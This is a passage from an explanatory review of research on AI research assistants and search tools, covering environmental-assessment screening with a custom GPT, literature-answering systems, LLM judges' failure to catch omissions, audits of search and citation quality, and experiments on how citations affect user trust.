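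The University of Cambridge announced that open-ended questions would come next. The team has since built the Conservation Evidence Copilot, which answers questions from the database and cites the studies. According to Evidence TAP, the team's current project, only invited testers can use it. None of the five papers on Evidence TAP's list tests answers to open-ended questions. The closest paper tests a system that finds and summarises studies for the database. The system found 97% of the studies in a large manual review. That is a good result for building a database, but an assistant can still omit a study that the database contains.

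### Screening projects against a complete list

Researchers can count omissions only if they know what a complete answer contains. South African law makes this possible for screening, the stage at which planners decide whether a project needs an environmental assessment. The law lists activities that require one, often with a threshold of size or capacity. A dam with a 15-metre wall on eight hectares of natural vegetation involves four listed activities: storing water, filling in a watercourse, clearing vegetation and building a high wall. The developer needs permission for each, and missing one can make the whole project illegal.

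Some of the researchers who had checked GPT-4's twelve-issue list tried to automate this step. In *Large Language Model-assisted EIA screening*, Cilliers, Bond and colleagues (2025) built a custom version of ChatGPT and gave it two of the legal lists, containing 96 activities in total. They told it to rely only on these lists, then gave it descriptions of 20 real projects from 2018 and 2019. They took the 87 activities in the projects' final assessment reports as the correct answers.

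The researchers revised the instructions twice. These counts come from their results for each project.

| Version | Main instruction | Activities found | Projects with nothing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the description with the lists | 46 of 87 (53%) | 6 of 20 |
| 2 | Check every component and threshold | 51 of 87 (59%) | 7 of 20 |
| 3 | Follow detailed checks for each type of project | 67 of 87 (77%) | 9 of 20 |

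Cilliers and colleagues give 79% for the third version, slightly more than their table supports. They call the first version's 53% "random at best", but picking a few of the 96 activities at random would find far fewer.

Even the third version missed something in 11 of the 20 projects. At one wind farm, it found six of nine activities, and at another it missed one that both earlier versions had found. Its results on new projects would probably be worse, because the researchers wrote its checks after seeing where the earlier versions failed on these 20 projects. For example, one check names the activity to look for in any project that stores mining waste, and the sample contained one such project.

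In 11 projects, the third version also flagged activities that didn't apply. In ten of them, it had assumed a detail that the description didn't give, such as a sewage pipe long enough to exceed the threshold, although it was instructed not to speculate. In the other, it treated transformer oil as a dangerous good. The national standard at the time did not, but that standard wasn't among its documents.

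Some omissions are understandable because the descriptions didn't always mention secondary works such as water pipelines, and the people who screened the projects usually also had technical reports. A custom GPT may also search its uploaded files for relevant passages instead of reading them in full, and the study doesn't report which happened. Still, the legal lists contained every activity that the system missed. Restricting a model to a complete text limits what it can add but doesn't ensure that it checks every entry. The researchers stopped at the third version because they expected further improvements to take more time than several years of screening by hand.

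### Open questions about the literature

There is no official list of everything that belongs in a review of scientific research, so tests of open-ended answers rely more on expert judgement. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built OpenScholar, a system that answers research questions from 45 million open-access papers. It retrieves passages, reranks them and drafts an answer with citations. The model then generates feedback on its draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks that the passages support its claims. OpenScholar can run on GPT-4o or on a small 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task.

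The researchers first measured how many of the cited papers did not exist. They also asked experts to compare AI answers to 108 questions with answers written by other experts. GPT-4o and the two Llama models in the table answered without search.

| System | Invented papers, computer science | Invented papers, biomedicine | Experts preferred the system | Tie | Experts preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
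| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, 8B model | 0% | 0% | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | – | – | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

OpenScholar invented no papers, largely because it cites by giving the number of a passage it has retrieved. Citing a real paper does not guarantee that the paper supports the claim, and OpenScholar did much worse on that. On the computer science questions, the 8B system scored 47.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines citation recall and precision, and the GPT-4o version scored 39.5. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a sentence without its own citation loses marks even when the citation in the next sentence covers both. Removing the reranker again made a large difference, lowering the 8B system's score to 28.2.

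Retrieval also improved the content of the answers. GPT-4o scored 45.0 for correctness on the computer science questions without search, 52.4 with ordinary retrieval and 57.7 with the full OpenScholar method. Two-fifths of that score is for general qualities, including length and citations, which favours a system that can cite. The rest depends on whether the answer contains the points that experts had listed as important. Ordinary retrieval did not produce a similar gain in the medical tests, perhaps because patients ask about established facts, while the computer science questions ask what researchers have published.

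The experts' preferences are harder to interpret. The people who wrote the answers spent nearly an hour on each, while those who compared them spent about five minutes. OpenScholar's answers were also at least twice as long as the human-written ones, but length explains little of the result. When the researchers shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the human length, experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% at full length.

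Experts explained some of their choices, and the researchers analysed 59 of these explanations. Coverage was a factor in 29% and citations in only 9%. Some experts noted that the system had cited outdated papers or overlooked more representative ones. Five minutes is enough to judge whether one answer is broader than another, but not to check the citations or find out what both answers left out.

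### How much of the literature research agents find

OpenScholar's models are now old. According to *Now in Nature* (2026), from its developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), OpenScholar led to ScholarQA, which now writes reports in a research assistant called Asta. The institute is extending the approach with DR Tulu, a deep research agent, which runs many searches in several steps and then writes a long report.

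Experts have rated some newer systems even more highly. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), they compared a system's surveys of research fields with human-written ones, and preferred the system's overall quality in 83.3% of cases and its depth in every case.

Results were much less favourable in a different kind of test. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that agents find with those that experts cited in their own surveys. The best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the expert-cited papers, and four of the seven scored below 10% on a measure combining recall and precision. In a later test, three newer agents reached at most 25.1% recall, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

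An agent with a recall of 25% has probably missed some important work, because these surveys covered their fields in depth. But it hasn't necessarily missed three-quarters of what matters, since an expert's reference list, like a court's citations in LegalCiteBench, is only one of many good ones.

An answer can get high ratings despite low recall. Suppose an expert compares two lists of a wind farm's impacts, one with eight items and one with five. The expert can easily see that the first covers more. If neither mentions damage to peat, the omission gives no reason to prefer either list, and the expert may not notice it.

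An assistant has to weigh papers as well as find them. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested 24 models against reviews in which medical experts had assessed all the studies on a question. The models were overconfident, and their performance tended to fall as the text grew longer. Unlike the experts, none of them treated low-quality findings with scepticism, so adding weak studies to their prompts could make their conclusions worse.

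### Whether LLM judges notice missing evidence

Many of these tests use an LLM to grade answers. If the LLM misses omissions, it will give high scores to fluent but incomplete answers, and a system trained on those scores will produce more of these answers.

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on reports by research agents. A language model introduced one fault into each report, and two people confirmed that the fault was there and that nothing else had gone badly wrong. The judge then scored the original and the damaged report separately, and passed only if it gave the original a higher score.

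Two of the seven kinds of fault in the reports were omissions. One was stating an important conclusion without enough evidence, examples or citations, and the other was leaving out or barely covering a key part of the question. The results table groups the first with invented facts and bad citations, and the second with irrelevant material, so neither column shows omissions alone.

| Judge | Missing coverage or irrelevant material | Missing evidence, false claims or bad citations | All faults in reports |
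|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39.7% | 51.8% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.1% | 32.5% |

Even the best judge missed more than half of the faults. The judges did no better on the agents' working notes, where one planted fault was ignoring relevant evidence the agent had already found. The best judge passed 38% of the tests for this fault and fabricated evidence combined.

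Judges did better when they scored a single passage instead of the whole report. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. The researchers found that this helped with both kinds of omission, which are easy to miss in a long text. But the researchers already knew which passage they had damaged. Someone checking an ordinary report would have to check every passage and would risk false alarms. They could also miss a subject that the report never mentions, because its absence may not leave a gap in any one passage.

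Human judges are not a fully reliable standard either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts compare answers to computer science questions developed from OpenScholar's benchmark. The experts agreed with one another in 55.0% of cases and with the LLM judge in 51.6%. If ties were not allowed, random choices would agree about 50% of the time. The judge's low agreement with the experts may therefore reflect the difficulty of choosing between two long answers as much as any flaw in the judge.

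A checklist makes omissions easier to catch because the judge can look for each point instead of having to think of it. The pancreatic cancer test and OpenScholar's computer science questions both used checklists. But the result depends on who wrote the checklist. For ten of their questions, Asai and colleagues had two experts write separate lists of what a good answer needs, then scored the same answers against both. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.6, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together in exact proportion.

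## Observation of deployed assistants: when they search and what they cite

Most of the tests so far used systems that researchers had built or documents they had chosen. Audits examine the assistants that companies have deployed, with their own search engines and citation formats. An audit can measure how often an assistant searches and how often a cited page supports a claim. It gives weaker evidence about causes, because outsiders can't see or change most of the system.

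### When assistants search

Amani and colleagues collected chat histories donated by 613 people, who had used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their data. The histories contain 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Over the whole period, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in about 3%. These averages understate how often the assistants search now, because the share of replies with a search has risen steadily on all four platforms.

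Questions about travel, weather, shopping and events led to the most searches, while questions about programming, mathematics and language led to the fewest. On ChatGPT, health questions led to a search much less often than travel questions. This makes sense if the aim is to catch facts that change, since hotel prices change weekly while the symptoms of measles stay the same. But it makes less sense as a way to prevent harm, because a wrong answer about a drug is usually worse than a wrong answer about a hotel.

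People ask different assistants different things, so the researchers couldn't use the histories to compare how readily each assistant searches. Instead, they sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through the companies' developer interfaces. All the prompts came from ChatGPT users, and half had originally led to a search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140, compared with 500 for ChatGPT, so a product built on a company's model may not search when the company's own chatbot would.

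The gap may be partly due to the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Amani and colleagues took the rules on searching from the system prompts of three OpenAI models and gave each model the others' rules. OpenAI did not release these prompts. Other people had extracted them from the models and published them, so the wording may not be exact. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led to a search.

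| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's rules | With GPT-4.1-mini's rules | With o4-mini's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Under its own rules, o4-mini is supposed to search whenever it is slightly unsure that its knowledge is current, and to search too much rather than too little. GPT-5.3-chat's rules are longer and also list cases where a search won't help, such as small talk or translating a text that the user has supplied. With those rules, o4-mini searched about a quarter less often than with its own. But when both models had the same rules, o4-mini searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, whichever set they used. In this experiment, the model's own tendency affected how often it searched more than the instructions did.

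GPT-5.3-chat's rules also require a search on medical, legal and financial questions where a mistake could have serious consequences. Given the low total, users probably shouldn't count on such a rule. The same rules require the model to search when a user explicitly asks, so a planner who wants current bat surveys does better to ask for a search.

### Whether searching improved the answers

Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model chose to search and ran the model on them again with search switched off. An LLM judge scored the answers for factuality from 1 to 5. The last column covers the prompts the model had answered without searching.

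| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search raised the accuracy scores of three models by 0.5 to 0.7 points and lowered Claude's by 0.12. The judge also scored completeness, which rose for all four models, including Claude.

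Each row covers a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the contrast. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only a few prompts, probably those it was least able to answer from memory. Claude searched on most prompts, including many it could perhaps have answered without searching. The difference in prompts can't explain the whole contrast, because Grok searched almost as often as Claude and still gained half a point.

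Claude's loss is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. When three of the researchers scored 30 answers for factuality, their scores were usually within a point of one another, but by a stricter measure their agreement was barely better than chance. The judge's prompt contained only the question and the answer. If the judge couldn't search, it may have marked down recent facts that were missing from its training data, which would lower the scores of answers based on a search. Claude's result is therefore weak evidence that searching made its answers worse. The gains for the other three assistants are more convincing, since this bias would have made them smaller.

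The models did best on prompts they answered without searching, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. The scoring probably exaggerates this result. For creative requests, the judge assessed internal consistency instead of truth, which is an easy standard for a birthday poem to meet. The experiment also didn't make the models search on these prompts, so it can't show whether searching would have helped.

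The four models came out between February and May 2026, and newer ones have since appeared. Current assistants may differ considerably in how often they search and how much they gain from searching.

### Support and suitability in CiteTrace

The largest audit of citations, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), appeared in May. It describes CiteTrace, a collection of 11,200 questions and the answers that ten models gave to them. The questions are the titles of popular posts on 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycles and home repair. The researchers chose subjects that require expertise and in which companies have something to sell. They told every model to use its search tool, so the audit shows what assistants cite when they search, but not when they choose to search.

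The models produced 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to assess. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, compared each passage with the page it cited.

In 30.6% of cases, the page failed to support the claim. The judge could not find the main claim on the page in 24.5% of cases and found only related material in 6.1%. Seo and colleagues do not count as failures the 7.1% of cases where the answer overstated the page's content or the 1.1% where the page contradicted the claim. If these are included, 38.8% of the citations lacked full support.

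The researchers assessed suitability with a fixed grid. The judge sorted each page by subject and type of publisher, and the grid gave that combination a mark from 1 to 5. Personal blogs and forums both get 1 in medicine, but forums get 5 in programming, where experts rely on them. Panels of ten raters for each subject largely agreed with the marks. By this measure, 27.1% of the citations were to unsuitable pages. The rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% in other subjects. The grid doesn't account for the quality of individual pages, so a careful blog post by a cardiologist fails and an outdated government page passes.

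| Model | Page did not support the claim | Unsuitable page | Pages from official institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% |
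| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 31.2% |

Models whose cited pages more often supported their claims tended to cite less suitable sources. Asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku repeated a warning about dizziness and bruising almost word for word from a fitness app's blog. The page supports the claim but is a poor medical source. GPT-5 cited the CDC, America's public health agency, for a figure on Covid-19 deaths, but the judge could not find that figure on the page.

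Seo and colleagues did not test why this happens. One possibility is that a blog post often answers the exact question someone typed, so the model only has to paraphrase it. An official page may cover the subject more broadly, so the model fills in the details from memory.

The search engine probably strongly influences which pages a model cites. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were among the most common results for ChatGPT and Grok, while Claude's search returned neither. In CiteTrace, models from the same company cited similar kinds of pages. Seo and colleagues report that the company behind a model accounts for 88–96% of the variance in models' average citation quality. Individual citations by the same model vary much more, and which model wrote a citation explains only about 9% of the variation in support.

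The model still affects how well a cited page supports the claim. Perplexity's reasoning model had a failure rate of 18.0%, about half that of its ordinary model, although the two models cited unsuitable pages at almost the same rate. Reasoning made no such difference for Grok.

### How far to trust the CiteTrace figures

The researchers selected the text to check differently for different companies, which weakens the comparison between them. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took about two sentences around each citation mark. Some of that text may have been unrelated to the cited page, which would make a failure more likely. For Anthropic and Google, they used passages that the companies' systems had already linked to a source.

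For Anthropic, the paper names a data field that, according to the company's documentation, holds a short extract from the cited page. If the judge compared that extract with the page, it was comparing the page with itself, and Claude's low failure rate means little. This may not have happened, because the paper describes the text as part of the answer, but the blood donation example looks very much like an extract. Even without Claude, the trade-off appears among OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, whose answers the researchers processed in the same way, although three companies are too few to establish a general rule.

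One model made all the judgements. It agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200 cases, but a different model could give different totals. The researchers also failed to download the pages for 36.8% of the citations. Forums and blogs blocked them most often, so they describe the citation failure rates they report as lower bounds. That is plausible for suitability, though they also missed many PDFs from research and official bodies, and including those would have lowered the rate of unsuitable pages. Nobody knows whether the missing pages supported the assistants' claims better or worse than the rest did.

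The paper's abstract gives the share of users who encounter at least one misleading citation as up to 96%, and other passages give it as up to 90%, but the study had no users. The results table gives the share of answers with at least one citation that failed on support, suitability or whether the page's purpose fitted the question. That share ranges from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for Grok with reasoning, and no table gives 90% as the maximum.

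As in the legal tests, a low failure rate per citation can become a high rate per answer. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on support, but it had nearly 13 assessed citations per answer, so 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure. Many of the flawed answers may still be useful, because a single link to a blog about tax is enough for an answer to count as flawed, even if everything the answer says is true.

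### Broken and invented links

A cited page can support a claim only if its link works. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested each cited address and recorded whether a page came back. When a link failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They classed the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and the address as invented if it didn't.

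They first applied this test to ten systems that had answered a set of research questions. Depending on the system, 5–18% of links were broken, and 3–13% of all links appeared to be invented. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Broken links | Apparently invented links |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
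| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many steps of searching and writing. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, so the combined rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the models with ordinary search, so the problem may lie with Gemini's agent rather than with deep research in general.

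The number of links also matters to a reader, because a long reference list can look thorough but take hours to check. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per question, of which about 21 (18.5%) were broken. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which about four were broken.

In a second test, three newer models answered questions from 32 fields. Across the three models, 5.4% of links were broken in business and 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied most between fields, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

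These rates of invention are much higher than the 1–2% that Amani and colleagues found. Part of the reason is probably the age of the models in the first test, but the definitions differ too. Amani and colleagues counted an address as invented only if the website returned a "page not found" error and the archive had no copy. Rao and colleagues also counted most other errors, such as a site that took too long to respond. The archive is incomplete, so both methods can mistake a real page for an invented one.

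Seo and colleagues found that 2–5% of the links from eight of the models they tested did not work, compared with 14–16% for Google's two. One model cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but at a web address that had since shut down.

Broken links are easier to fix than unsupported claims because a program can detect them. Rao and colleagues released a short program called urlhealth and let three models use it to check and replace the links in their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

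The improvement is large, although those final figures are probably a little too low. The paper also says that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links and 0.5% of Gemini's were likely invented, and the share of broken links cannot be lower than that. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked it, but most of those sampled opened in an ordinary browser.

A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less. It ran the check but kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links didn't work. The experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model could pass by replacing a broken link about bat deaths with a working page about bats in general.

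### Finding the source of a news quotation

In an earlier audit, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools passages from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

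Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time and rarely declined to answer. DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 passages to the wrong source. Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages for 154 of its 200 passages, sometimes after identifying the article correctly. The paid tools gave confident wrong answers more often than the free ones.

Some publishers had blocked the companies' web crawlers, so the researchers didn't expect the tools to find every article, but they did expect a tool to report when it found nothing. Blocking doesn't explain all the failures. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's crawler, and the newspaper's owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten passages and gave no link for it.

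Tracing a quotation is an unusual use of an assistant and may be an especially hard one. An assistant that shortens the request to a few keywords loses most of the exact words a search engine could match. The researchers ran each query only once, and the companies have since replaced the models. The results are better evidence of how these tools behaved in early 2025 when a search failed than of how often current assistants cite the wrong page.

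### Google's AI Overviews

Many people now read AI answers without opening an assistant. Google puts an AI Overview, a short summary with links, above the ordinary results of some searches, and says more than two billion people see these summaries. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026.

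Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the searches, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Overviews appeared for 26.6% of health searches but only 7.5% of political ones. Google says it limits them on sensitive topics, though it evidently doesn't treat all such topics alike. About half of the searches concerned sport, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often someone researching a wind farm would see an overview.

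The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%. In 42% of the overviews, every claim had support.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not read posts or videos on sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages also changed before the researchers saved them, so an overview might correctly give the afternoon's temperature but appear unsupported. Mainly for this reason, climate searches appeared to have the lowest share of supported claims,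 at 48%. Health searches had the highest, at 94.8%.

The 11.0% is not directly comparable with CiteTrace's 30.6%, so the gap doesn't show that Google's overviews are three times as reliable as other assistants. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Seo and colleagues judged every citation separately. Suppose a sentence giving a number of bat deaths cites three surveys, and only one contains that number. Xu and colleagues would count no failures, and Seo and colleagues would count two failed citations out of three. CiteTrace also covers harder questions.

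Xu and colleagues also compared the cited websites with Google's ordinary results, using published credibility ratings for news and information sites. The overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole, where half the links led to social media and similar platforms. But the top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources, so people who read only the first few results gain little in source quality from an overview.

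Within this one product, the quality of the sources was only weakly related to how well they supported the claims. This makes it less likely that CiteTrace's trade-off is unavoidable. The trade-off may instead reflect differences in how companies built their search and citation systems.

### Unsupported claims that may be true

One AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' audit stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, but none of the pages it cited mentioned the site. This claim is unsupported but may well be true. Another overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it, which is a reason to think the claim is wrong.

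CiteTrace contains similar cases. In one, a Grok model gave the number of layers in YOLO, an image recognition system, and cited a tutorial that doesn't include it. Seo and colleagues class the claim as fabricated, but they say the facts are correct and come from the original research paper.

Their judgement of GPT-5's claim about Covid-19 is harsher than necessary. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of infected people did not die. The CDC page doesn't state that figure, but readers can calculate it from the page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths in the United States. Those estimates give a death rate of 0.63%, so about 99.4% survived.

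*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on medical questions, assessed support and accuracy separately. To assess support, the researchers used a program that compares statements with the pages they cite. It could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements, because the others had no citation or depended on a page that the researchers couldn't recover. In one overview, Google told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. To assess accuracy, the researchers used marking schemes based on physicians' judgement.

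The audits differ in whether they checked the truth of the answers as well as their sources.

| Audit | What it checked about sources | Whether it checked truth |
|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Whether links exist and support the claims | Yes, with LLM judges |
| Seo and colleagues | Support, suitability and purpose | No |
| Rao and colleagues | Whether links work | No |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Whether the tool named and linked the right article | Yes, against the original article |
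| Xu and colleagues | Support and credibility | No |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Support | Yes, with physicians' marking schemes |

Amani and colleagues come closest to measuring how often unsupported claims are false. They split answers into single claims and looked for support in the cited pages, then in pages the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in an uncited page. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page from the search.

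LLM judges then scored the claims for factuality. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, claims supported by the link beside them averaged 3.47 out of 5, and claims without support averaged 2.84. Unsupported claims scored lowest on all four platforms, but the gap varied from a quarter of a point for DeepSeek to a full point for Grok. A lack of support is therefore a reason to doubt a claim, though not proof that it is false.

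## User experiments: how citations affect trust and checking

People often argue that citations make an assistant's answers safer because readers can check them. This depends on readers actually checking and being able to judge what they find. A citation may also make people more willing to accept an answer without checking it. User experiments have measured both effects, though seldom together.

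### Trust in answers with real and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers after the text. For 110 of the people who saw citations, the links came from a Google search for the answer's wording. For another 87, they were random links from other participants' questions.

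Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so random citations raised it by only about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues write that the increase held even when the citations were random, but they never directly compared all the answers with random citations to those with none. Given the number of ratings and how widely they varied, a gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

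Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 American adults read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same answers with clickable references. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects are small but probably real, and they were larger among people without a college degree and people who don't work in technology.

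For some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a bad link. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is not statistically significant, and the data make a fall of more than about 0.05 unlikely. Most of the bad links were broken, and the estimate for working links to irrelevant pages is too imprecise to rule out a fall in trust larger than the whole benefit of having references. The experiment changed only one reference per answer, so it doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

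Google's answer to a question about government policy to fight inflation mistakenly included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding references significantly raised trust in this answer, although the article's title was enough to reveal the mistake.

### Preference for more citations

People also seem to prefer answers with more citations when they ask their own questions. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users question two unnamed assistants with search and vote for the better answer. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

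The researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from differences between the two answers. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so each unit of difference on the model's scale raised the odds of winning by about 23%. For roughly 800 conversations, an LLM judge compared the claims with the cited pages. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims made no significant difference.

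Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more often and have room for more citations of every kind, so some voters may have chosen the fuller answer without caring about its links. Mistakes by the judge would also make supporting and irrelevant citations look more alike. But if many voters had checked the links and cared about support, irrelevant citations should have been clearly less popular.

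Voters also favored different sources from those an expert might recommend. Answers that cited social media or community platforms such as Substack tended to win, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to lose. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news.

The number of links is a poor guide to quality. Rao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's links were twice as likely to be broken. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 had a higher citation rate than Gemini 3 Pro (97.8% versus 84.7%) but was less accurate (85.0% versus 93.7%). Training a model on votes like those in Search Arena could teach it to add links whether or not they support its claims.

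### How often people open the links

Few people open the pages that an AI answer cites. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Google users clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. These figures match those in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which come from the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, so they don't show how people behave now. Many of the searches may also have been too trivial to need checking.

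People check somewhat more when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, without mentioning the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and students had little reason to worry about mistakes on questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

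In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Checking meant resting the mouse on a citation, which showed the web address but not the page. Participants reported less trust in the answers they checked.

This result is a correlation, because participants chose which answers to check. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source, and Ding and colleagues favour this explanation. An odd web address could also raise the doubt, or a difficult question could cause both the doubt and the check. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign which answers each person checks. Participants who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, so the check itself may have had little effect.

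On average, Li and Aral's participants spent 5.9 seconds longer on an answer when it had references. If one person in ten read a source for a minute and the other nine read no sources, the average would be about the same. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but a bad link in that answer did not significantly lower their trust in it.

### Whether the chance to check makes answers safer

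A citation helps a reader avoid an error only if the reader opens the page, the page reveals the error and the reader recognises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners open the link for 12% of an assistant's false claims about a wind farm. The page reveals the error 60% of the time, and when it does, the planners recognise it 80% of the time. They catch about 6% of the errors (0.12 × 0.6 × 0.8).

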